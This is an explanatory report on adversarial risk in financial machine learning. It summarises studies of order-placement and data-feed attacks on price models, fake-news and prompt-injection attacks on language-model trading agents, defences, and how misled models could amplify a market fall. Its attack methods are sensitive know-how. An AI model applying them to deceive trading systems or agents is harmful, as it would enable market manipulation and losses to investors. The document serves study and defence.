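# Adversarial risk in financial machine learning: what supervisors and traders understand, and how markets could be protected

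## Trading models, deceptive inputs and the bodies that supervise them

Adversarial risk in financial machine learning is the risk that someone deliberately misleads the models that trading firms use to predict prices. Firms fit these models to past market data instead of writing the rules by hand. Programs fitted to data can produce badly wrong outputs when someone makes a small, carefully chosen change to their input. Researchers demonstrated this on spam filters in 2004 and on image-recognition networks about a decade later. Since 2020, a few groups have demonstrated it on models that forecast share prices.

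An attacker who fools one firm's trading model may cost that firm money. If the same trick fools many firms' models at once, the firms could all buy or sell together and move the price sharply. Experiments on historical data support the claim that the models have this weakness, but whether real markets are in danger is disputed. The people responsible for those markets therefore face two questions: how well do trading firms and their supervisors understand the risk, and what would it take to protect markets from it?

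### From market data to an order

EU law counts trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its price, size or timing. Software that only routes orders to an exchange does not count, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains. High-frequency trading is very fast algorithmic trading, in which each decision takes a fraction of a second and no human can check it first.

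Suppose a company's shares trade at around 10 euros. The exchange keeps an order book, which is its list of waiting buy and sell orders, with their prices and sizes:

| Side | Price (€) | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.03 | 400 |
| Sell | 10.02 | 500 |
| Sell | 10.01 | 300 |
| Buy | 10.00 | 300 |
| Buy | 9.99 | 400 |
| Buy | 9.98 | 500 |

Nothing trades while the highest bid is 10.00 and the lowest asking price is 10.01. If a new order arrives to buy 400 shares at up to 10.02, it takes all 300 shares on sale at 10.01 and then 100 of those at 10.02. This one modest order has raised the lowest asking price by a cent. Most order books fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. The trading firm Optiver calls this price-time priority in its guide for newcomers, *Orders and the order book*.

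The exchange publishes changes in the order book as they happen, and short-term trading models run mainly on this stream. The Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) examined a sample of high-frequency firms in 2022 and describes how they use the stream in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. The firms first turn it into features, numbers that each summarise one aspect of the market, such as the quantity waiting in the book, the recent price trend, volatility, or the imbalance between buyers and sellers. They compute the same feature over many time windows, so a model can have hundreds or even thousands of features. A price-prediction model, which can be anything from a linear regression to a neural network, then combines the features into a forecast. The firms regularly update the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature counts.

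In the algorithms that AFM examined, hard-coded rules turned the model's forecasts into orders, and these rules could only send, amend or cancel orders. In AFM's simplest example, the rule sends a buy order if the model predicts a higher price one second from now. Real rules also allow for transaction costs, the order's place in the queue, delays and regulatory limits, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021), one of the first studies to test attacks on such a system. AFM found no firm in its sample using reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which action to take, though some firms said that trading algorithms of this type might use it in the near future.

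The small book above can illustrate the whole chain. Suppose the model has one feature, the imbalance *I*, which is the number of shares buyers want minus the number sellers offer, divided by the sum of the two. Both sides have 1,200 shares waiting, so *I* = 0. The model puts the chance of a price rise at 1 / (1 + e^(−2*I*)), which is 50% for a balanced book, and the execution rule is to buy when that chance exceeds 55%. Now somebody adds an order to buy 600 shares at 9.98. No shares change hands and the best prices stay the same, but *I* rises to 600 / 3,000 = 0.2 and the forecast rises to about 60%. The firm therefore sends an order to buy 100 shares at 10.01, which trades at once. That trade changes the book, and every other firm's model receives the change as new data.

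The model receives the same number whether the newcomer wanted 600 shares at 9.98 or planned all along to cancel the order. The model has done what its builders intended if the newcomer wanted the shares. Planning to cancel makes the order spoofing, which means it was placed to give a false picture of supply or demand.

### Noise, error and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. Some arithmetic shows why a model may fail on such changes even if it copes with the many small changes in market data that nobody chose.

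Suppose a model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. It adds up the weighted features and turns the total *s* into the probability of a rise, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). When the total is zero, the forecast is 50%. If noise then shifts every feature by 0.01, up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel. The total typically moves by about 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or 0.03, and the forecast changes to 51% or 49%. Someone who knows the weights could instead shift every feature by the same 0.01, but up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift then raises the total, which moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1, and the forecast rises to 73%.

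A real attacker has less freedom than this, because the features all come from the same order book and one order changes many of them together. Even so, two studies found that chosen changes did far more damage than random ones. Goldblum's team compared its attacks with randomly placed orders, and Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, compared theirs with random noise of equal size.

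Price forecasts are often wrong even when no one is attacking the model. Goldblum and colleagues point out that profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points. A firm can tolerate ordinary errors because they fall in both directions and a slight edge adds up over thousands of trades, but an attacker causes errors at a time and in a direction that suit the attacker. Because ordinary errors are so common, a firm can learn almost nothing from one bad forecast about whether someone caused it.

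### Kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference report AI 100-2, provides the standard vocabulary. It excludes failures that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. It groups attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal: to stop a system from working, to extract private information from it, or to make it produce predictions that serve the attacker. Misleading a price forecast belongs to the last group, called integrity violations.

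The report also sorts attacks by when they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data on which a firm trains its model. In what the report calls an evasion attack, the attacker changes the inputs to a model that is already trained and in use. Traders can do this unusually directly, because an order placed on an exchange goes straight into the data that other firms' models receive. Someone who wants to fool a camera, by contrast, must alter a physical object and hope that the alteration survives the photograph. Goldblum's team studied attacks made by placing orders. Nehemya and colleagues studied attacks that alter price data on its way from a broker to the trading firm. Those attacks require a break-in or a dishonest broker, while anyone with access to the market can place an order, at the risk that the order is filled.

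People often conflate poisoning and evasion. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes the two separately but discusses both under the heading of poisoned data. The defences differ because a firm can take its time inspecting stored data before training on it, but has to act on live data within moments. The two can still overlap, because firms keep updating their models on recent data, and deceptive orders that mislead a model today may be in its training data next month.

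Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its structure, settings and training data. Few real attackers have that, and Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings, though many published versions let the attacker submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover the range in between, where the attacker might know, for example, which features a model uses but not its weights.

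Trading firms guard their models closely and do not let outsiders query them, so an outsider sees only the models' orders, mixed in with everyone else's. The usual workaround is to train a substitute model, build a perturbation against it, and use that perturbation on the real target. This works to the extent that the perturbation has transferability, the tendency of a perturbation made against one model to mislead other models too. An attacker might already know something about the target model. AFM found that many firms share a similar subset of features, and warned that a rival with similar data might infer how those features affect other firms' predictions.

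The difference between single-input and universal perturbations matters more in markets than in most other settings. If *f*(*x*) is a model's forecast from an input *x*, a single-input perturbation is a change *d* made for one particular *x* so that *f*(*x* + *d*) is wrong. The attacker needs *x* to calculate *d*, but an order book, unlike a photograph, may change completely before the calculation is finished. When the input covers a period of time, the attacker would also need to know how that period ends before placing the first order. A universal perturbation avoids both problems. It is one fixed change *v*, prepared in advance on past data and kept below a maximum size, for which *f*(*x* + *v*) gives the attacker's chosen answer on most inputs, including new ones. Both trading studies use universal perturbations for their more realistic attacks.

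These categories all describe what is possible, and most of the evidence for them comes from laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues describe real-world evasion attacks on face-recognition checks for unemployment benefits and on a commercial detector of phishing pages, but none on a trading system. Among 4,600 web pages that the phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation, so real attackers may not use optimisation if simpler methods work.

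### Who supervises

Supervisors are public authorities that oversee financial firms or markets. Some check that individual firms are sound, meaning that they control their risks and hold enough capital to survive their losses. Others police market conduct, which includes catching manipulation and checking that firms manage their trading systems properly. A third group monitors the stability of the whole financial system, including dangers that arise when many individually sound firms do the same thing at the same time.

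If an attacker tricked ten firms' models into selling the same company's shares within the same second, a soundness supervisor would look into a trading loss, perhaps a small one, at one of its firms. The conduct supervisor would try to find the manipulator. A stability authority would be concerned with whether other traders and markets could absorb the ten firms' combined selling.

| | Soundness of firms | Conduct in markets | Stability of the system |
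|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial Policy Committee of the Bank of England |
| US | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, for banks | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for shares; Commodity Futures Trading Commission, for futures and most other derivatives | Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs |
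| EU | European Central Bank, for the largest euro-area banks; national authorities; European Banking Authority, for common standards | National authorities; European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), for common standards | European Systemic Risk Board |
| International | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | International Organization of Securities Commissions | Financial Stability Board |

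The international bodies have no direct power over firms. They agree standards, which their members then write into their own rules.

Many of the firms that trade fastest are not banks, which complicates the division between supervisors of conduct and supervisors of soundness. In the UK, the FCA supervises both the conduct and the soundness of most of them. Among investment firms, the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises only a few of the largest. In the US, the SEC sets capital requirements for securities dealers. Dutch firms that trade with their own money answer to both the AFM and the Dutch central bank, according to the trading conference TradeTech's profile of their trade association. The AFM covers conduct and the central bank covers soundness.

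In the EU, national authorities supervise algorithmic trading day to day, and their practices have diverged. ESMA (2026) published a briefing in February to make them more consistent in areas such as testing, governance and the checks firms run before sending an order. Two months later, the AFM announced that in the third quarter it would ask a number of investment firms and banks for the validation reports from the yearly assessments of their trading systems. It also told firms that it expected them to have a concrete understanding of the risks of machine learning.

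## How small changes to market data mislead a trading model

The simplest price-prediction model calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, the score *s* = *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. An attacker who can change each input by at most *e*, in whichever direction helps, can move this score by up to

*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Each input with a nonzero weight adds to this sum, so a model with thousands of inputs can give a badly wrong score even if *e* is too small to notice. In the earlier example of 1,000 features with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, changing each feature by 0.01 moved the score by 1 and the forecast from 50% to 73%.

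The formula does not contain *x*, so in a linear model the same set of changes moves the score by the same amount whatever the market is doing. Such a set of changes is called a universal perturbation. The arithmetic also explains transferability. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but 200 of the 1,000 have the opposite sign. The attacker's changes push its score up through 800 features and down through 200. The score rises by 0.6, and the forecast goes from 50% to 65%. The attacker only needs to know that the second model has learned roughly the same relations from the data.

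Neural networks respond almost linearly to small enough changes in their inputs. The slopes of the output with respect to each input, together called the gradient, then take the place of a linear model's weights. An attacker can calculate the slopes, use them to change the inputs slightly, and calculate them again. A universal perturbation is harder to find for a network because the slopes differ from one example to the next. The attacker has to search for one change that succeeds on many past examples.

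Traders who attack a model by placing orders can change its inputs only indirectly, through the orders they add. One input that researchers have used is the size-weighted average price, which multiplies each price in the order book by the number of shares waiting there, adds up the results, and divides by the total number of shares. With 100 shares bid at 9.99 and 100 offered at 10.01, the average is (999 + 1,001) / 200 = 10.000. If someone bids for 20 more shares at 9.99, it falls to (1,198.80 + 1,001) / 220, or about 9.9991. The model receives a lower price even though nothing has traded and the best prices are the same. The extra demand lowers the average because the new shares add weight to the lower of the two prices.

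### Attacks by placing orders

In a study posted in 2020 and published in 2021, Goldblum and colleagues used this average as the only input to their models. They took Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, keeping only the first and busiest hour of each day. For each company, they trained on 16 days and tested on the next four. They calculated the average over the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices every hundredth of a second, so one minute of data gave 6,000 numbers. From these, the model predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

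The team trained three kinds of model on each share: a linear model; a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain neural network; and an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. The weakest, the linear model for Nvidia, beat guessing by less than one percentage point, with a standard error of about half a point, so it may have learned very little.

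To simulate an attack, the researchers replayed the historical order book and inserted extra orders. Each inserted order stayed in the book until any trade took place at its price, and the simulation then counted it as filled. An order that waits for ten seconds changes 1,000 of the 6,000 averages, so the attacker could not change each input separately. The simulation calculated how each order affected the model's error, and the researchers used this to improve the orders step by step.

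The researchers measured the size of an attack in three ways. Cost is the change in the total value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute. Capital required is the money an attacker would need if every order filled. Relative size is the attacker's shares as a fraction of all shares in the order book. The average cost was less than a dollar for every model and company, because few orders filled and prices rose about as much as they fell. The researchers therefore limited the capital required to $100,000 per attack. The random orders they used for comparison required more than $2 million in capital.

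| Company | Model | Accuracy, untouched data | With random orders | With chosen orders | Average capital for chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford | MLP | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | $34,513 |
| General Electric | MLP | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
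| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | MLP | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

Adversarial orders that made up about 0.4% of the shares in the order book cut the accuracy of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) for Ford from 37% to 7%. The MLPs were more accurate than the linear models on all three stocks, but they lost more accuracy under attack. Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and about a fifth as many were traded. An attacker who has to trade whole shares cannot make fine adjustments to such an order book.

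These were white-box attacks, and they required the attacker to know the future. Goldblum's team therefore also tested universal perturbations on Ford. They used the training days to prepare a fixed sequence of orders that would push the model toward one chosen forecast, then replayed it on the test days. They counted how often it changed a correct forecast into the chosen wrong one. A sequence made against the MLP succeeded 36% of the time on the MLP itself, 12% on the linear model and 40% on the LSTM. A sequence made against the linear model succeeded less often, but again worked best on the LSTM, at 31%. The researchers think the LSTM had seemed fairly robust in the first experiment because its gradients gave the attacker poor directions, a problem called gradient masking.

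The universal attacks failed more than half the time, counting only forecasts that were correct before the attack. But their orders made up only about 1% of the order book, and they also worked on models they weren't designed for.

Some of the orders the optimisation produced looked like spoofing, although nobody had programmed such patterns in. In one single-input attack, the orders sat mostly at the edges of the book, away from the best prices. The universal sequences placed orders on alternate sides of the book to create an artificial dip or peak in the average, and the models then predicted a recovery. Goldblum and colleagues describe ordinary spoofing, which US law has banned since 2010, as a crude handmade adversarial perturbation, and they warn that optimised versions may be harder to detect.

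Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, built a small simulated market in which other traders can react to the attacker, which is impossible in a replayed order book. Forty investors, about half of them buyers and half sellers, trade with one market maker, a trader that always quotes both a buying and a selling price. The market maker moves its quotes according to which side of the book has more shares waiting. The attacker cannot see this rule, so it trains a substitute model on the public order book and places small orders calculated to mislead the market maker.

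Miot ran a million trading rounds for each version of the market. With the adversary present, the market maker's average profit was 67% of what it had been without one. When a trader placing random orders replaced the adversary, it was 71%, so choosing the orders carefully added little. On the substitute model, carefully chosen changes had done far more damage than random ones. Most of that advantage probably disappeared because the adversary had to turn the changes into orders, and a trader cannot remove other people's orders from the book. The adversary also lost about 50,000 on average, while the ordinary investors lost less than they had without it.

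### Attacks on the data feed

Someone who tampers with a data feed can change the prices a trading model receives without placing any orders. In the attacks that Nehemya and colleagues considered, an intruder on one trader's connection would mislead only that trader, while false data from a dishonest or hacked broker could reach all of its clients.

The study used minute-by-minute prices of companies in the S&P 500 index from September 2017 to February 2018. Each input covered 25 minutes, which the researchers condensed into 17 features, mostly recent returns, volatility and trends. They trained three neural networks of different designs to predict whether a share's price would be higher or lower five minutes later. The networks were right 66% to 68% of the time on new data, compared with 50% for guessing.

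The attacker in this study wants the networks to predict a rise. The algorithm looks for a universal perturbation *v*, no larger than a limit *ε*, that produces this forecast for at least a fraction *δ* of past examples. It starts with *v* = 0 and goes through 120 examples from three days in January 2018, in batches. If too few examples in a batch produce the forecast "rise", it finds the smallest further change that would make enough of them do so and adds this to *v*. If *v* is then larger than *ε*, the algorithm shrinks it to the limit. It stops once *v* produces the forecast for enough of the examples, or after a set number of rounds.

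The resulting changes were about 0.02% of the share price, or less than four cents for shares that cost about $141. The researchers tested them on data from six later weeks, with equal numbers of rises and falls. In white-box tests on five large companies, the networks predicted a rise for more than 92% of the altered inputs on average. The networks would probably have predicted a rise for about half of the unaltered inputs, because the test data were balanced. Random changes of the same size moved the proportion of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points.

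The universal perturbation was prepared on data from a normal market, and the attack gradually weakened in later weeks. It was least effective in the fifth week, from 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times. Such an attack may therefore be least reliable during market turmoil, when widespread selling by misled models could do the most harm.

In the black-box tests, Nehemya and colleagues prepared a change against one network and used it on the other two. It produced the chosen forecast 93% to 95% of the time for IBM and Apple, about as often as in the white-box tests. However, all three networks were trained on the same data and used the same code to calculate their features. The researchers suggest that the shared code explains the result, and they worry most about traders who download the same open-source software.

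Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026), in *SAMLAF*, summarise experiments that measured what a wrong forecast costs the firm, which neither Goldblum's team nor Nehemya's did. They had searched more than 7,000 papers and found only five on the security of learned models in trading systems. They criticise these five for assuming unrealistic attackers and for looking at the model instead of the whole system. Their own system used an LSTM to forecast the next day's prices of 38 shares and earned 25% over a simulated two years. The attacker knew nothing about the model's inner workings and could make one small change to one share's price on one day.

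More than 60% of these changes reduced the system's final return. In one example, a tiny shift in the forecast changed one trade, which affected how much money was available for all the later ones. The attacker could not tell in advance whether a change would hurt the system or help it. Any small error that altered the later trades might lower the return about half the time, so the experiment is better evidence that the system was fragile than that an attacker could control it.

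### Language-model agents and false news

Some trading systems also process text. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes an early attack in which researchers misled price-prediction models by quoting an influential person's tweet with a word or two changed. More recent experiments use large language models, either to score news for another program or to make trading decisions as agents.

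In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested a trading system that combined an LSTM's price forecasts with a language model's judgement of whether each headline was good or bad for a company. Over 14 simulated months, the system earned 19.2% on ten large US shares, compared with 7.9% without the news. The researchers then altered one company's headlines on one day, and repeated this for every company and every day with news.

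One version of the attack replaced letters in the company's name with look-alikes from another alphabet. The system failed to match 99% of these headlines to the company, and its return fell by 3.7 percentage points on average. The other version used text that is invisible on a web page to make good news seem bad, which lowered the return by 3.2 points on average. The largest loss, 17.7 points, came from an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, but an attack on Nvidia headlines the next day raised the return by 4.6 points. The look-alike letters only made headlines disappear, as an ordinary fault in a news feed might, so much of the loss may come from the same fragility seen in the experiments on prices.

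An attacker can also invent a news item instead of slightly altering genuine data, and the agent then makes the trade that a true report might justify. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested this in about 10,000 decisions on 15 US shares. Their agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether to buy, sell or hold based on prices, technical indicators and news. Adding one invented item changed the decision in 62% of trials. Prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the agent's instructions, changed it in only 14%. The agent's decision never changed in 150 runs with nothing added, so chance does not explain these results.

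Two of the invented items changed the agent's decision on all 15 shares every time. The wording mattered more than the claim, since rewording one item without changing its claim reduced its success rate from 100% to zero.

More capable models were only somewhat harder to mislead. Wang and Saxena's five strongest attacks changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. GPT-4o ignored fake indicator readings because they contradicted the real ones in its data, but it acted on 93% of the invented facts because it had no data to check them against. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every fake item when the researchers labelled the items as adversarial, but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items looked like ordinary headlines. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but Wang and Saxena argue that ordinary investors' agents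 will mostly run on cheap, fast models.

The experiment shows that these agents act on reports without checking them, but it included no comparison with people. Changing a decision can be reasonable, and a careful human investor might also cancel a purchase after reading that the company's chief executive had been arrested.

The financial effects were also less dramatic than the success rates. A single fake item had little effect on an agent's final balance. Under a sustained campaign, each fake item led the agent to place about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power as the attacker wanted, but whether the agent gained or lost depended on how the market moved. Agents misled into buying by fake good news ended up $1,309 better off on average, because prices happened to rise.

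Other experiments found smaller effects. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes AutoRedTrader, a program that writes fake financial news and improves it using a trading agent's reactions. In the test, 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. Wang and Saxena note that this test used Bitcoin data. Success rates are not directly comparable across agents, markets and kinds of fake news.

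In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured returns instead. They simulated one month of trading in about 100 large US shares, without fees. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% when the researchers added fake news. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with the fake news and spread its money much more widely. The researchers conclude that the fixed sequence partly protected it. But in their other tests this agent earned only about 1% with no attack, so it is hard to say how the fake news affected its return.

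Yan and colleagues also gave an agent false prices. When the data showed Microsoft and Apple falling by about 60%, the agent spent 78% of its cash on what looked like bargains. It sold everything the next day, after the false prices recovered. A day later, it made no trades because it still counted the Apple shares it had sold as part of its holdings. The worst loss in the study, 61%, happened when the researchers falsified an agent's record of its holdings. An attacker would need access to the owner's system to do that.

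### Defences and their costs

A firm could try to detect altered data and discard it. Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on examples of the exact perturbation they would have to find, an advantage no real defender would have. One detector failed, and the other caught more of the altered inputs but also raised many false alarms. Both got worse over the weeks. The researchers suggest that detecting altered data requires modelling normal prices, which is nearly as hard as predicting them.

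The firm could instead train its model on altered examples labeled with the correct answers, a method called adversarial retraining. When such examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack produced the attacker's chosen forecast about 70% of the time, down from more than 90%. But the model's accuracy on clean data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. Since guessing gives 50% on both measures, the firm would lose about half of its model's advantage over guessing to remove about half of the attack's effect. Few firms would accept that loss to guard against an attack that may never happen.

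Nehemya's team also suggests comparing data from several brokers. This costs money, and feeds can differ for ordinary reasons such as delays. The comparison would expose false data from one broker but not deceptive orders on an exchange, because those are real orders and appear in every accurate feed.

A program that removes hidden text and flags names that mix alphabets might stop some of the tricks that use news. Rizvani and colleagues assumed that the trading system did neither. Invented reports are harder to filter out. A false report that a chief executive has been arrested may have exactly the same words as a true one, so a filter that looks only at the text will block both or neither.

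Wang and Saxena had more success when they divided the decision among several agents. Attacks changed a single agent's decision in 75% of trials. They changed only 9% of decisions by a team in which three analysts examined the company separately, a fourth agent combined their views, and a fifth made the trade. But when three analysts debated the news before the trader decided, attacks changed 74% of decisions, because the discussion turned one false report into an apparent consensus. The first team made few trades even without an attack, so it may also be somewhat slower to act on genuine news. It does take longer to decide, which matters when news loses its value within minutes.

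A limit on how much an agent may trade on one unconfirmed report would reduce the damage from a false report, even if nobody recognised it as false. Few published designs have such protections. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic trading agents and found none that both verifies where a report came from and checks it against other sources. None of the seven projects that had released their code enforced a limit on positions or losses outside the language model. Commercial systems may have better protections than these research prototypes.

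### How closely the experiments resemble real trading

None of these researchers attacked a trading firm's own model. Goldblum's team chose simple models as a test bed and did not try to match what firms use. If a model barely beats guessing, most of its forecasts may be so uncertain that a small change to the data is enough to alter them. A firm that trades only on its strongest forecasts might be harder to fool. Real models use many features, which gives an attacker more small effects to add up, but a single order may move some features in a direction that works against the attacker. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

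The costs of an attack are uncertain too. The average cost in Goldblum's simulation, less than a dollar, leaves out transaction fees and does not show the minutes in which the attacker's orders fill just before the price moves the wrong way. Goldblum's team did not measure whether the attacker could profit from the false forecasts. Miot did, and the adversary lost money. An attacker with another motive, such as harming a rival or disrupting a market, might accept a loss.

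Speed is another obstacle, because even orders prepared in advance have to reach the exchange in time, and other traders may respond to them. Nehemya and colleagues argue that placing orders can work only in thinly traded shares, because the order book of a busy share may change completely before the attacker has finished. Goldblum's results suggest the opposite, since Nvidia, which had the fewest shares changing hands, was the hardest of the three to attack. Both may be right, because heavy trading leaves an attacker less time, while light trading may limit how finely the attacker can adjust the book. In that case, few shares would suit the attack well.

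It is also unclear how well an attack would transfer to a model that another firm built independently. In both of the 2021 studies that tested transfer, the substitute and the target learned from the same data and used the same features. AFM found that many firms use similar features, which makes some transfer plausible, but the firms' training data, forecast horizons and execution rules may differ.

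Attacks on the data feed avoid most of these problems, but they require a break-in or a corrupt broker. Nehemya's team calls its targets high-frequency traders, but they received one price a minute from a discount broker and forecast five minutes ahead. The firms that AFM examined work from the exchange's own stream of order-book changes. The experiment is therefore more relevant to small traders who rely on a single broker for their data than to the fastest firms.

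False news requires the least access. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post in public. Possible targets already exist, because in 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. But Wang and Saxena put each fake item directly into the agent's news feed and did not measure how often a post from an unknown account would reach it.

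## How misled models could move a whole market

A false forecast can move the whole market only if many firms' models go wrong at about the same time and the firms then trade in the same direction. For a market to fall, the usual buyers must also hold back, and the falling price must push other investors into selling. The same process can drive prices up, but falls are easier to follow.

### From a false signal to a wave of selling

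An attacker could place orders that make a share look likely to fall. The exchange sends the same data to every firm, so the attacker can reach them all at once. The more alike the firms' models are, the more of them the orders are likely to mislead. In Goldblum's experiments, orders designed to mislead one model also misled others, though all the models had learned from the same data.

The danger an attack poses to the market depends heavily on whether firms' models fail together, which its average success rate does not measure. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of misleading each of ten firms' models, so it misleads three on average. The chance that seven or more fail at once is about 1% if the models fail independently, but 30% if all ten firms run the same model, because then either all of them fail or none do.

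For the market to move, the models' errors must then lead to trades. A model whose forecast changes from "rise" to "no change" may not trigger a sell order. Some errors lead to buying instead. When Goldblum's team created an artificial dip in the data, the models predicted a recovery. Firms that forecast ten seconds ahead may also react to something that firms forecasting an hour ahead ignore. Position limits also restrict how much a firm can sell, however strong its forecast.

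Many firms can sell at once without moving the price far if enough buyers are waiting. In the small order book described earlier, buyers want 300 shares at €10.00, 400 at €9.99 and 500 at €9.98. If ten firms each sell 100 shares, the best bid falls by 0.2%, to €9.98. But if the buyers have cancelled half of their orders, only 600 of the 1,000 shares can be sold at these prices, and the other 400 have to be sold for less.

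Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, which earn the gap between their buying and selling prices and try not to hold many shares. When a price falls quickly, a market maker cannot tell whether the sellers know something it doesn't, so it may lower its bids or stop bidding. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, warned that high-frequency firms are more inclined to withdraw when markets are extremely volatile, according to Finextra's *Top bank official calls for speed limits on high frequency trading*. The fall can end here if market makers keep quoting or long-term investors buy at the lower price.

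If prices keep falling, investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell. Suppose a fund holds €100 million of shares, bought with €10 million of its own money and €90 million of loans, and its lenders let it hold shares worth up to ten times its own money. A 1% fall cuts the shares to €99 million and the fund's own money to €9 million. It may now hold only €90 million of shares, so it must sell €9 million. If the fund had borrowed only €50 million and its lenders limited it to shares worth twice its own money, it would need to sell only €1 million. Lower borrowing, spare cash or lenders willing to wait would reduce these forced sales.

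The selling can spread to other assets when a fund raises cash by selling whatever it can. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes a recent case that did not involve misled models, in which hedge funds reducing their borrowing contributed to a fall in the prices of French government bonds. Many hedge funds follow similar strategies in several countries' bonds, so the selling could have spread, but the effect on other markets, including UK government bonds, was limited.

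### The arithmetic of amplification

A simple formula shows how much the later selling could add. Suppose that a first shock lowers the price by *d* percent, and that each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further *m* percent. The first fall causes a second one of *m* × *d*, which causes a third of *m*² × *d*, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the total is

*d* × (1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …) = *d* / (1 − *m*).

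A shock of 0.5% grows to 1.25% if *m* is 0.6, and to 5% if *m* is 0.9. It takes much longer to do so in the second case:

| Rounds of further selling | Total fall if *m* = 0.6 | Total fall if *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 0.80% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 0.98% | 1.36% |
| 5 | 1.19% | 2.34% |
| 10 | 1.25% | 3.43% |
| 20 | 1.25% | 4.45% |
| No limit | 1.25% | 5.00% |

If *m* is 0.9, almost a third of the fall is still to come after ten rounds. A pause in trading or the arrival of new buyers could prevent the rest. The time available for either depends on who is selling. A round may take less than a second if trading programs are responding to each other, or a day if funds are selling to meet margin calls from their lenders.

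The value of *m* depends on how much selling a fall triggers and how far each sale moves the price. If each 1% fall triggers €30 million of sales, and each €10 million of sales lowers the price by 0.2%, *m* is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If some market makers withdraw and €10 million of sales then lowers the price by 0.3%, *m* rises to 0.9. The total fall becomes four times as large, although each 1% fall still triggers only €30 million of sales. If €10 million of sales lowered the price by 0.4%, *m* would be 1.2. Each round would then be larger than the last, so the formula would no longer apply, and the price would keep falling until the sellers ran out, buyers arrived or trading stopped.

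The calculation can include buyers by subtracting their effect from *m*. If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further 0.9% and purchases that raise it by 0.3%, *m* is 0.6. If the purchases outweigh the sales, *m* is negative and the final fall is smaller than the initial one. With *m* at −0.5, an initial fall of 0.5% ends as a fall of about 0.33%.

The formula assumes that *m* stays constant, that sellers never run out, that no news arrives and that trading never stops. In practice, *m* may be close to zero and then jump when the price reaches a level at which lenders demand cash or many automatic sell orders take effect. The values used here are illustrations. Both an attacker and a supervisor would find it hard to know *m* in advance.

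### The crashes of 2010 and 2013

Two real events followed parts of this chain. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated together and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September.

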